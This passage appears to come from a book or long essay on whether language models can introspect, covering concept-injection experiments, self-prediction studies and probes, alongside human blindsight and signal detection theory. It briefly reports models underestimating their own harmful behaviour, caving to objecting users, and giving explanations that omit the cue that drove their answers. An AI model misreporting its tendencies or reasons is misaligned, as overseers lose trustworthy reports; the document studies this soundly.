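To see whether models ever do better than this, Comșa and Shanahan judged two cases by their definition of introspection, an accurate report caused by the state it describes.

In the first example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Human writers often describe their work this way, and the model most likely produced the whole account by imitating them. Even the more plausible parts don't meet the definition unless the model's actual process caused them.

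The second case concerns the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If "Yes" scores 5 and "No" scores 3, a temperature of 1 gives "Yes" an 88% chance. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 98%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 73%. Developers set the temperature outside the model, so a model cannot know it from its training.

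When run at a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its recent responses. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the text and the text led to the report. In their high-temperature example, the model did not report its temperature accurately.

Anyone who read the same responses could have made the same guess, which is a good reason to set a stricter standard. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the information must be unavailable to outsiders without special access. The temperature report doesn't meet that condition. A better test would plant something inside the model that doesn't appear in the text.

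### Injected thoughts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced such a test in 2025. The researcher records a model's activations on text about some concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activations on neutral text. The difference, v, is a direction that stands for the concept. While the model processes a later prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations:

new activation = h + α·v

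where α sets the strength. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose text about bread gives (1, 4) and neutral text gives (1, 1), so v = (0, 3). With α = 2, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (3, 7). The researcher has told the model that she may inject "thoughts" into it, and now asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

Because the experimenter controls the cause, as in the study of the claw and the snow scene, she can check the model's report against it. According to Wu's summary, the best models succeeded about 20% of the time. Ferrara (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that the production models Lindsey tested raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

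Lindsey required a model both to detect the injection and to name the injected concept. But injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread anyway. A model could therefore detect that something was odd, guess at the concept, and say "bread" only because the injection had made that word more likely.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could detect and identify concepts injected into them. They used 821 concepts and injected them at many different layers. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models were much worse at identifying the concept. Even at the best layer, Qwen named it correctly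 only 14% of the time and Llama 13%.

Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, apparently the models' defaults when they couldn't identify the injected content. If the models had partial access to that content, a model injected with "bread" might have guessed a related word such as "cake".

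In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the injected word. This improved the model's ability to name the word much more than its ability to detect the injection, which suggests that the two rely on different processes. The researchers compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. On this comparison, the model does detect something unusual but then makes up what it was.

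Even detection needs careful interpretation, because an injection can make a model more willing to say yes to strange questions. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as readily as in itself. At the other layers, it said yes more often to the question about its own injected thought than to any of these other questions. That difference is the evidence for detection, and it is smaller than the headline rate.

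### The same question asked differently

Pearson-Vogel's team found signs that content can be accessible too. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about it. Without further information, the model had a 0.3% chance of answering "yes" after an injection and a 0.2% chance without one. When they first gave it a document explaining how it might detect an injection, those chances rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

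They also had the model pick the concept from a numbered list of nine. With one of their prompts, it identified "programming" almost every time, "death" 89% of the time and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". They read these choices from activations shortly before the final layer, and the signal weakened sharply in the last two or three layers.

This counts against the strongest version of Lederman and Mahowald's view, but not decisively. They object that Pearson-Vogel's method does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed towards its name. Injecting a concept also made the model more likely to say yes to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, sometimes by 26 percentage points. The explanatory document helped two Qwen models but lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A model's "no" may therefore depend as much on how the question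 is worded as on what the model can detect.

Ferrara got a much more negative result with eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. He altered the models' activations in some runs but not others, and asked them whether anything had changed. He scored their answers by AUROC, the chance that an altered run gets a higher score for "something changed" than an unaltered one. The models got about 0.5007, and guessing gives 0.5.

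The models nevertheless contained this information. In two of them, a linear probe distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes scored almost perfectly, so the test could detect the ability when it was present. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence after an alteration, and its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

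Ferrara concludes that current open models cannot introspect on changes of this kind. This seems too broad, because his largest model was much smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's, which partly succeeded. The injection methods also differed, so either size or method might explain the disagreement. The injection studies support the claim that models' reports can be false, as with "apple". They give less support to the claim that models cannot report accurately, because a better prompt or some training sometimes enables them to.

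### Descriptions that would fit any model

Nisbett and Bellows found that outsiders could guess how students would explain their judgements almost as well as the students could. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues made the same comparison for language models' knowledge of grammar. This knowledge shows in the probabilities a model gives to sentences, so they compared those probabilities with the model's answers to questions about the sentences. They found no sign that models' answers reflected privileged access to their own probabilities.

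In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what 12 models said about their own behaviour with how they behaved in nine tests, such as whether they lied under pressure or gave up a correct answer when a user objected. For the test with objecting users, they measured how often a model gave in on each school subject, then asked it to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

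Models given only a description of the situation could barely predict their own behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When researchers asked them what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same questions, their answers predicted each model's own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28.

Other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35. That figure overstates how well they did, because averaging their answers cancels out some errors. A fairer measure is how much better a model's answers fit its own behaviour than another model's, and that difference was only 0.02.

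The same school subjects were hard for all the models, so they had little that was distinctive to report there. But in the tests of whether they followed company policies while carrying out tasks, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and they still predicted it poorly. Larger models from three leading laboratories did no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

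The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower its estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. This could be a sincere error, like people's tendency to flatter themselves, but it could also come from training the model to present itself well, or from something more like concealment. The results cannot distinguish between these. They do support the view that a model's descriptions of itself come from a general theory of AI systems, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson said about people. But the results concern predictions, and a model that is bad at predicting what it will do might still be able to say why it gave a particular answer.

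### A report that shares its cause with the behaviour

A model can correctly describe why it made a choice even if its description doesn't come from the information that produced the choice. Similarly, a shopper who has read about a bias in a psychology paper could use it to explain a purchase correctly without introspecting. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for direct evidence that the same internal information produces both a model's choices and its description of them.

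Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five features of a product. Suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine. He gives noise a weight of −0.8 and price a weight of −0.2, and ignores the other three features. On scales from 0 to 1, machine A scores 0.2 for noise and 0.9 for price, and machine B scores 0.7 for noise and 0.1 for price. A is worth −0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.34 to him and B is worth −0.58, so the model should choose A. The model was trained on the correct choices and never saw the weights.

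The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, to state the weights. Because they had generated the weights at random, the model could not guess them from common sense. Early in training, its choices already matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, the match between choices and hidden preferences improved only to 0.92, while the match between stated weights and choices rose to 0.83, even though nobody had trained the model to report anything.

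To see what had changed, the researchers built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in whether they reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still did, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The similarity between the two tasks' contribution patterns averaged 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical.

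The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if training has stored it in layers early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing information to use it. A further experiment is consistent with this. A 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its preferences became much better at it when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report can meet both of Comșa and Shanahan's conditions, but it is a narrow case. With a similarity of 0.34, the two tasks could still work quite differently, and Gregor's preferences are arguably facts the model has learned about a character rather than the model's own reasons. The location account might explain why Claude could not describe how it did addition, if its explanations could not draw on the pathways it used, but nobody has tested this.

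The models with inaccurate reports are as relevant to the comparison with people as those with accurate ones. They made the right choices from information that they could not properly use in their reports, which supports the claim that a system can be unable to report what caused its choice. Surgery had a similar effect on P.S. by separating his speech from the snow scene, but further training removed the barrier in the models.

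### When an explanation leaves out the cause

Researchers usually know only that something influenced an answer and that the model's explanation doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, created this situation deliberately. He gave four small models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three of the four models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

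Nobody could tell which stocking shoppers the position had influenced, but Eftekharizadeh could run every question with and without the expert's opinion and see where the answer changed. This is strong evidence that the model's explanations were incomplete. It doesn't show that the model couldn't access the expert's opinion, which was still in the text when the model explained itself.

An explanation that doesn't mention the expert's endorsement also doesn't show that the model ignored the endorsement while explaining. If a model writes, "Option C fits the dates best," it could have built this reason from the answer C alone, or it could have written the same sentence because the endorsement made it argue for C more firmly.

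Researchers therefore have to look inside, and Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual methods can mislead there too. He proposes matching each kind of evidence with a control that resembles the real test in every relevant way except that it carries no information about which option the expert named:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another possible reason for the result | Control |
|---|---|---|
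| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for producing any text | Test other components of equal general importance |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Copy activations from a run with a different cue |
| A direction in the activations predicts which option the expert named | The information is present but unused | Fit a direction to shuffled labels and intervene on that |

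Only the difference between the real test and its control can be attributed to what the expert said. If altering the cue's direction changed the explanation's probabilities by 10 points, and altering a direction fitted to shuffled labels changed them by 7, the expert's statement would account for at most 3 points.

Something close to this happened in his strongest case. He found a direction that predicted the cue very accurately, and altering it had the largest effect of any test in the study, clearly more than altering a random direction. But altering a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so he did not count the result as evidence that the explanation used the cue.

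A failed test also leaves the question open under his standard, because the model may use the cue through another direction or in a form that a linear method misses. He therefore records a failure as "not established" rather than "not used". The fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real and control edits differed in size. He reported both the pass and the flaw, and did not change the rule after seeing the result.

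## Blindsight: responding to what one denies seeing

Split-brain patients often say that they saw nothing on their left while their left hand picks out the matching object. A similar mismatch occurs in some people who have lost the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that passes most visual information to the rest of the cortex. Someone who loses the left half of this area goes blind on the right. When pressed to guess, some of these people can still point to a light on the blind side or tell which way something moved. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this ability blindsight.

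Most researchers think blindsight proves that people can use visual information without being conscious of it. A minority think the patients do see, very poorly, but are reluctant to call it seeing.

### Guessing correctly on the blind side

Weiskrantz's patient D.B. had damage to the right primary visual cortex and reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how the researchers flashed a light on that side and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but when he pointed instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

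D.B. could tell an X from an O without seeing them, but probably by the slant of their lines. Weiskrantz later decided that D.B. was not recognising shapes. D.B. did no better than chance when the two figures had lines of matching orientation, and he couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

In these forced-choice experiments, the patient must pick one of the permitted answers and may not say "I don't know". The researcher may ask whether a line is horizontal or vertical, or present a stimulus in one of two time intervals and ask which one contained it. In both cases, a person with no information would be right half the time.

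The most studied patient, G.Y., lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. In some experiments he judged the direction of movement on his blind side almost perfectly. In 1997 Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black circle during one of two intervals and asked G.Y. which interval it appeared in. When they told him where to expect the circle, he was right 98% of the time at one location and 97% at another, and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials. Even if all his mistakes fell on the trials where he denied awareness, he was right on over 90% of those trials.

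T.N. lost the visual cortex on both sides at age 52, in two strokes 36 days apart. According to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, he walks with a stick and needs a guide. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test in which small white circles were shown at 64 positions and he could report none of them. Yet he distinguished facial expressions above chance, and in 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked down a corridor full of obstacles without help. The corridor result is striking because he wasn't asked to guess anything, but it comes from a single walk by one patient.

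Many people with this kind of damage have no blindsight. The 12 patients in *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* scored between 44% and 55% on four forced-choice tasks, which is what guessing produces.

### Ways around the damage

A macaque called Helen gave researchers an early clue to how blindsight might work. A year after Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex, she seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that the surgery had left intact an older pathway from the eye to the midbrain, which frogs use to see. He sat with Helen and rewarded any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts.

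In people, the midbrain structure on this older pathway is the superior colliculus, which can pass visual information on through the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain. Another candidate route starts at the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay that normally supplies the primary visual cortex. Some of its fibres skip that area and go directly to V5, also called hMT+, a region specialised for movement. *Blindsight relies on a functional connection* compared patients with and without blindsight and linked the ability to this direct route, not to the pulvinar. That would fit G.Y.'s ability to detect movement. A simpler possibility is that small islands of the primary visual cortex survive in some patients. Researchers could not rule this out for D.B. because metal clips in his brain prevented them from mapping the damage.

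Identifying these routes does not settle whether the patients are conscious of what they respond to. *Area V5* describes G.Y. as consciously aware of fast, high-contrast movement and links this awareness to activity in V5, so information that bypasses the primary visual cortex may still produce conscious vision.

### How caution can look like blindness

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two cases apart from how willing they are to say yes. In an invented example, a clinic tests a patient named Henrik with a faint spot of light.

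Henrik's visual system is somewhat active even when the screen is empty, and its activity varies from moment to moment. If we set the average level for an empty screen at 0 and measure in standard deviations, the average rises to 2 when the spot appears. The difference between the two averages is his sensitivity. The levels overlap, so an empty screen sometimes produces more activity than a spot does. Henrik therefore needs a cut-off, known as the response criterion, to answer "yes" or "no".

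If he sets his cut-off at 3, it is one standard deviation above the average for a spot, and only about 16% of spots produce activity above it. In a two-interval task he needs no cut-off, because he can choose the interval with more activity. The difference in activity between the two intervals averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2. He therefore chooses correctly with a probability of Φ(2/√2) ≈ 92%, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

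| | Cut-off at 1 | Cut-off at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to a spot | 84% | 16% |
| Says "yes" to an empty screen | 16% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right one of two intervals | 92% | 92% |

With the stricter cut-off, Henrik denies seeing most of the spots but is just as good at choosing which interval contained one. Even when he denies seeing anything in either interval, he chooses correctly about 91% of the time. A doctor who asked only "Did you see it?" would conclude that he was nearly blind, although we have assumed that one signal produces both his reports and his choices.

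Phillips and Block call this the "problem of the criterion". It had already undermined some claims about subliminal perception. In studies from 1898 onwards, people with normal eyesight said they could not make out distant or dim figures, then guessed them well above chance. Critics argued that these people had seen the figures faintly but had not been confident enough to say so. In 1983 John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith applied the same argument to blindsight.

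### The case that blindsight patients see

Phillips (2021) revived this argument in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. He thinks whenever patients perform above chance by choosing deliberately, they consciously see something, but it is so unlike ordinary sight that they set a very strict cut-off for reporting it.

In 1998 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found direct evidence of a strict cut-off. They estimated G.Y.'s cut-off from his answers to yes-or-no questions and found that it lay 1.87 standard deviations above the midpoint between the stimulus and no-stimulus averages. G.Y. was therefore almost as cautious as Henrik, the invented patient, whose cut-off is 2 above his midpoint. For moving stimuli, G.Y. was equally sensitive in yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks, and Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that his blindsight for movement resulted from using a different cut-off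 in each task.

If patients are only being cautious, changing the question should change their answers. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed bright spots all over G.Y.'s field of view. When told to press a button whenever he saw something, he almost never pressed it for spots on his blind side. When told to press it whenever he was aware of something, he pressed it for identical spots across large parts of that side. Weiskrantz had found the same with another patient, E.Y.

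The number of answers a patient can choose from also matters. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called G.R. when she could only answer yes or no. When she used a four-step scale from "no experience" to "clear experience", she reported vague experiences where she performed above chance. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested another patient, S.L., in two experiments. Some trials that she called guesses when offered two options seem to be ones she would have called weak experiences if offered four. When she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance.

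S.L.'s case gives Phillips little support, however. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, point out that she performed at chance in four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time. She was therefore often aware of something other than the feature she had to judge. But someone who performs at chance in most tasks barely has blindsight, so her case doesn't help Michel and Lau much either.

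More generally, Phillips expects awareness and performance to rise and fall together. In *The Riddoch syndrome*, Zeki and ffytche (1998) found that they did in G.Y., though with marked variability. In some blocks of trials, he performed above chance without reporting any awareness. Of the seven patients Antony Morland and colleagues studied, only three could discriminate moving stimuli, and all three reported being aware of them.

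### What G.Y. might be seeing

If G.Y. sees, why would he deny it for decades? Phillips's answer starts with a series of experiments by Iona Alexander and Cowey in 2010. G.Y. could identify a patch as red or green almost perfectly, but not at all when they uncovered it slowly. He distinguished red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% if he kept his eyes closed until the patch was already there. He seemed to notice how strongly the patch stood out when it appeared, rather than its colour, and he said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green.

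G.Y. described moving objects as like "a black shadow moving on a black background". A person with experiences like this could reasonably answer "no" when asked whether he saw anything, especially if he can compare them with normal vision in the other half of his visual field. Phillips adds that G.Y. may get bored over hundreds of trials, and that he knows his fame in the laboratory depends on his not seeing.

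Michel and Lau accept that patients sometimes have experiences on the blind side, but they doubt that these experiences explain the correct answers. Knowing that something is there doesn't tell a patient whether it is horizontal or vertical. This objection is weaker for colour, because G.Y. could have taken "strong" to mean red and "weak" to mean green. It is less clear how he could have judged movement, since noticing that something stands out doesn't reveal its direction. Phillips suggests that a patient might notice where an object appears and disappears, and work out from that which way it moved.

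### Equal performance, unequal awareness

Michel and Lau most stress a result from a 2011 experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on G.Y.'s good side so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Boredom or a cautious personality can't explain the difference, because both figures come from the same man in the same experiment.

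Phillips replies that equal scores don't mean equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lit lamp that a traffic light is red, and will be right as often as anyone else. If things on G.Y.'s blind side look very different to him, he may use a stricter cut-off there. Michel and Lau answer that people with normal vision find it hard to keep different cut-offs for different places at once. They also object to assuming unreported experiences just to account for a difference in reports. I think this is the hardest result for Phillips to explain. His explanation is possible, but it needs evidence of how G.Y. sets his two cut-offs other than the difference in reports it is meant to explain.

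They also argue from a comparison between tasks. In theory, a person's sensitivity in a two-interval task is √2 times their sensitivity in a yes-or-no task, because two samples give more information than one. This is why Henrik, with a yes-or-no sensitivity of 2, was right 92% of the time. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) found that the rule held on G.Y.'s good side but failed for stationary stimuli on his blind side, where he did better at forced choice than his yes-or-no answers predicted. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports the same failure in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex, again only on the affected side.

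A cut-off that varies from trial to trial can produce this gap, but one that is strict and fixed cannot, because the calculation already corrects for strictness. Suppose that Henrik's cut-off averages 3 but varies with a standard deviation of 1. This adds to the variation in the signal and raises the total standard deviation from 1 to √2. His measured yes-or-no sensitivity drops from 2 to 1.41, although he still picks the right interval 92% of the time. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves and found signs of it in how G.Y.'s answers depended on his previous ones.

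The two sides disagree about why the cut-off varies. Phillips thinks that people learn to keep their cut-off steady by using what they see every day, and that G.Y. ignores his blind side outside the laboratory. G.Y. would have to ignore movement less, since the √2 rule held for it. Michel and Lau find this plausible but note that nobody has shown that patients use movement on the blind side in everyday life. They suggest that a patient's cut-off varies because he has no experience of the stationary object to guide him, so he has to work out where to set it.

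### Two places for a threshold

These exchanges reflect a disagreement about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a policy about when to say yes. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which a signal produces no experience. They give the example of neurons that respond to elephants, which occasionally fire when no elephant is present without causing faint visions of elephants. Brain damage might leave this threshold much too high, and the patient would then truthfully deny seeing something his brain had detected well enough for a guess.

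Henrik's answers to the clinic's questions cannot show whether 3 is the level at which he is willing to say "yes" or the level at which experience begins, because his numbers would be the same in both cases. He has faint experiences that he doesn't mention in the first case and none in the second.

Michel and Lau offer other evidence that some criterion shifts are perceptual. In 2019 Miaomiao Jin and Lindsey Glickfeld altered the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice on some presentations. This changed how readily the mice responded but had little effect on their sensitivity. Because the alterations were unpredictable, the mice could hardly have been adjusting a response policy. This supports the existence of perceptual thresholds in general, though it doesn't show that G.Y. has an abnormal one.

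Phillips prefers his account because it needs only one kind of criterion, and because it is easier to understand how rewording a question could change someone's willingness to say yes than how it could change what they see. But a patient might say he is "aware" of a flash because he noticed his eyes move. Michel and Lau ask what evidence could convince someone who regards every criterion as a reporting policy. If two conditions match in sensitivity, such a person will always attribute a difference in reported awareness to caution.

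### Bets and forbidden answers

Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey hoped to avoid these problems by not asking about awareness. In 2007 they had G.Y. say whether a stimulus was present and then bet on his answer. The idea behind post-decision wagering is that someone conscious of the stimulus will know when he is right and bet more on those trials. Phillips reports that G.Y. was right 70% of the time but placed the better bet only 48% of the time.

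G.Y.'s betting seems to show that he was unaware of what he knew, but bets also depend on attitudes to risk. Suppose, with invented stakes, that he can bet £10 or £5, and wins or loses the amount he bets. At 70% correct, a £10 bet earns him £4 on average and a £5 bet earns £2, so he would do best by betting £10 every time, even if he had no idea which answers were right. If he still made small bets, he may have disliked losing money or not realised how well he was doing. Critics such as Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher raised the fear of losses, and others pointed out that a fixed strategy could win.

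In the 2011 experiment, G.Y. was as willing to bet on the blind side as on the good side, so Michel and Lau argue that fear of losses cannot explain the results. He seemed to know that he was doing well on both sides, but on the blind side his high bets were less closely related to whether he was right on that trial. This is a middle position, in which someone trusts his guesses as a group but cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Phillips replies that a poor sense of one's own accuracy doesn't establish a lack of consciousness, since people with normal vision also judge their accuracy imperfectly. The information may, for example, fade between the decision and the bet.

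In a 2008 exclusion task, Persaud and Cowey showed G.Y. a striped patch in the upper or lower part of one side and asked him to name the place where it had *not* appeared. A person who sees the patch above can easily answer "below". If the patch influences him without his awareness, he may give the answer he is supposed to avoid.

On his good side, G.Y. followed the instruction better as the patch became clearer, but on his blind side he did worse. With the clearest patches on that side, he named the actual location 62% of the time when he was supposed to avoid it, and 64% of the time when he was supposed to name it. (The figures Phillips quotes for avoiding the location are worse than chance, which would be 50%, although *The nature of blindsight* describes his exclusion performance as at chance.) Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information could not have been conscious, or he would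 have used it to answer correctly.

Phillips shows how a cautious person who sees poorly could get the same result. Suppose G.Y. adopts the rule "choose the place with the stronger signal, unless I actually see the patch, in which case choose the other". If his cut-off for "seeing" is very strict, he will hardly ever switch. A score of 64% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.5. With that sensitivity and the strictness Azzopardi and Cowey measured in their experiment, he would name the forbidden location about 60% of the time, close to the observed 62%. The stimuli in the two experiments differed, so the near match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows that the exclusion result is compatible with degraded conscious vision.

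He also questions why unconscious information should behave this way. G.Y. had time to think and was choosing deliberately. If he could use the information to choose the patch's location, calling it unconscious does not explain why he couldn't use it to choose the other location. Defenders of the orthodox reading might say that G.Y. experienced the information only as an urge to give a particular answer, with nothing to tell him that it came from the patch. The task is still useful for measuring whether a person can use a piece of information flexibly. Researchers have since given a version of it to a language model.

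### What follows on each reading

If the orthodox reading is right, people can deliberately base a choice on something they are not conscious of, so good performance alone never shows that someone is conscious of what they are responding to. G.Y.'s "no" would be a true report of his experience but a poor guide to the information in his brain. The orthodox reading would also give neuroscientists a reason to look for consciousness in whatever his damaged side lacks, which some think is signals returning to the primary visual cortex and others think involves areas at the front of the brain.

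Even then, blindsight would support a narrower claim than the popular one that patients see everything without knowing it. D.B. could not recognise shapes, and G.Y.'s sensitivity to contrast on the blind side is about a hundredth of normal. Patients also tend not to use the information they have until someone asks them to guess. Philosophers often give the example of a thirsty patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water on his blind side, though Phillips points out that such a patient couldn't recognise a glass anyway, and that a strict cut-off would discourage reaching as well as reporting. So it would be odd to say that a patient who guesses "horizontal" believed all along that the line was horizontal. He has information that affects one kind of answer, and he may not use it for anything else.

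If Phillips is right, blindsight is not evidence of unconscious vision, and G.Y. is like a healthy person straining to read a distant sign. Even so, people with severe damage to the primary visual cortex can get over 90% of some forced-choice judgements right on trials where they deny being aware of anything. A "no" also depends on the cut-off as well as the signal in any system that has to turn a graded signal into a yes or a no, including a language model whose threshold for saying "yes" has shifted. Before treating a denial as evidence that someone is unaware of information, a researcher would need to measure sensitivity separately, offer more than two answers, and check whether the denial persists when the question uses "aware" instead of "see".

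## Information a language model carries but does not report

If the classifier in the stationery example was right, the model carried the information that printer paper was in stock when it answered that the shop had run out. The model may weigh the right information but require too much evidence before answering "in stock". The information may be left over from an earlier step and not used by any later one. Or it may affect which orders the model ships but not what the model tells the owner.

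Interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If the cut-off is in the wrong place, moving it should correct the answers. If no later step uses the information, changing it should make no difference. If only some outputs depend on the information, changing it should affect only those outputs.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion followed in half of the problems. In the other half, one change of meaning, such as adding a "not", had made a valid conclusion invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half of the problems.

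The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's activations to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The problems followed 30 proof patterns, so the researchers trained the probe on 29 patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. The probe's AUC was 0.96.

AUC is another name for AUROC, so an AUC of 0.96 means that a random valid conclusion scored higher than a random invalid one 96% of the time. If two valid conclusions score 5 and 2, and two invalid ones score 3 and 1, the valid conclusion scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it at 0.75, even if every score then fell on the "valid" side of the cut-off.

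That is roughly what had happened to the model's own answers. The researchers looked at the difference between its scores for the two words:

margin = score for YES − score for NO

This can be measured from the model's output scores, without a probe. The margin, which is the YES score minus the NO score, had an AUC of 0.887, so it was usually larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one. But all 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. With invented but realistic numbers, a valid conclusion might get a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5. The model would then prefer YES to NO with a probability of 97% for the valid conclusion and 92% for the invalid one, and answer YES to both.

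Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off from 0 to about 2.93, again choosing it on 29 patterns and testing it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well, although it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. No other cut-off could have done much better. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.7, and the best possible cut-off gives an accuracy of Φ(1.7/2) ≈ 80%.

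Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, accuracy rose to about 82%, and the order of the margins stayed much the same. The examples seem mostly to have changed how readily the model answered YES. When the model could write out its reasoning first, it got 90% right, which is more than a new cut-off could achieve, so the reasoning probably helped with the logic itself.

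Changing the cut-off does not always make a model's answers match the information it carries. When the researchers told a larger Qwen model to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model had separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each group. The largest model they tested separated valid from invalid conclusions very well, but 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO.

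The probe's result also does not establish that the model knows which conclusions are valid. A probe trained on activations for the conclusion without the premises still had an AUC of 0.82. Adding a "not" often makes a sentence less plausible, and a probe can detect that without any logic. Invalid conclusions that swap who did what to whom, and so keep all the same words, provide better evidence. For these, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the model must have been using the premises in some way.

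The probe still predicted the verdict somewhat better than the margin did, by 0.076 in the smallest model and by about 0.01 in the two larger ones, so a little information may not reach the output. Villuri and colleagues also found that claims about hidden knowledge are much harder to support when models write their own conclusions. Visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness about as well as a probe, and sometimes better.

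The model already leaned heavily towards YES before developers trained it to be agreeable, so that training does not fully explain its YES answers.

Of the three explanations, this one best fits Phillips's account of blindsight, in which one signal produces both the guesses and the denials and an extreme threshold accounts for the difference. G.Y. said "no" too often and the model said YES too often, but the same calculation applies to both. The model's threshold is easier to locate than G.Y.'s. Michel and Lau argued that a patient's threshold might come before experience, so that he truthfully denies seeing something. The model's final scores still rank most of the valid conclusions above the invalid ones, so its faulty threshold must come after the last layer, where it acts as a rule about when to say yes.

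### Information that makes no difference to the answer

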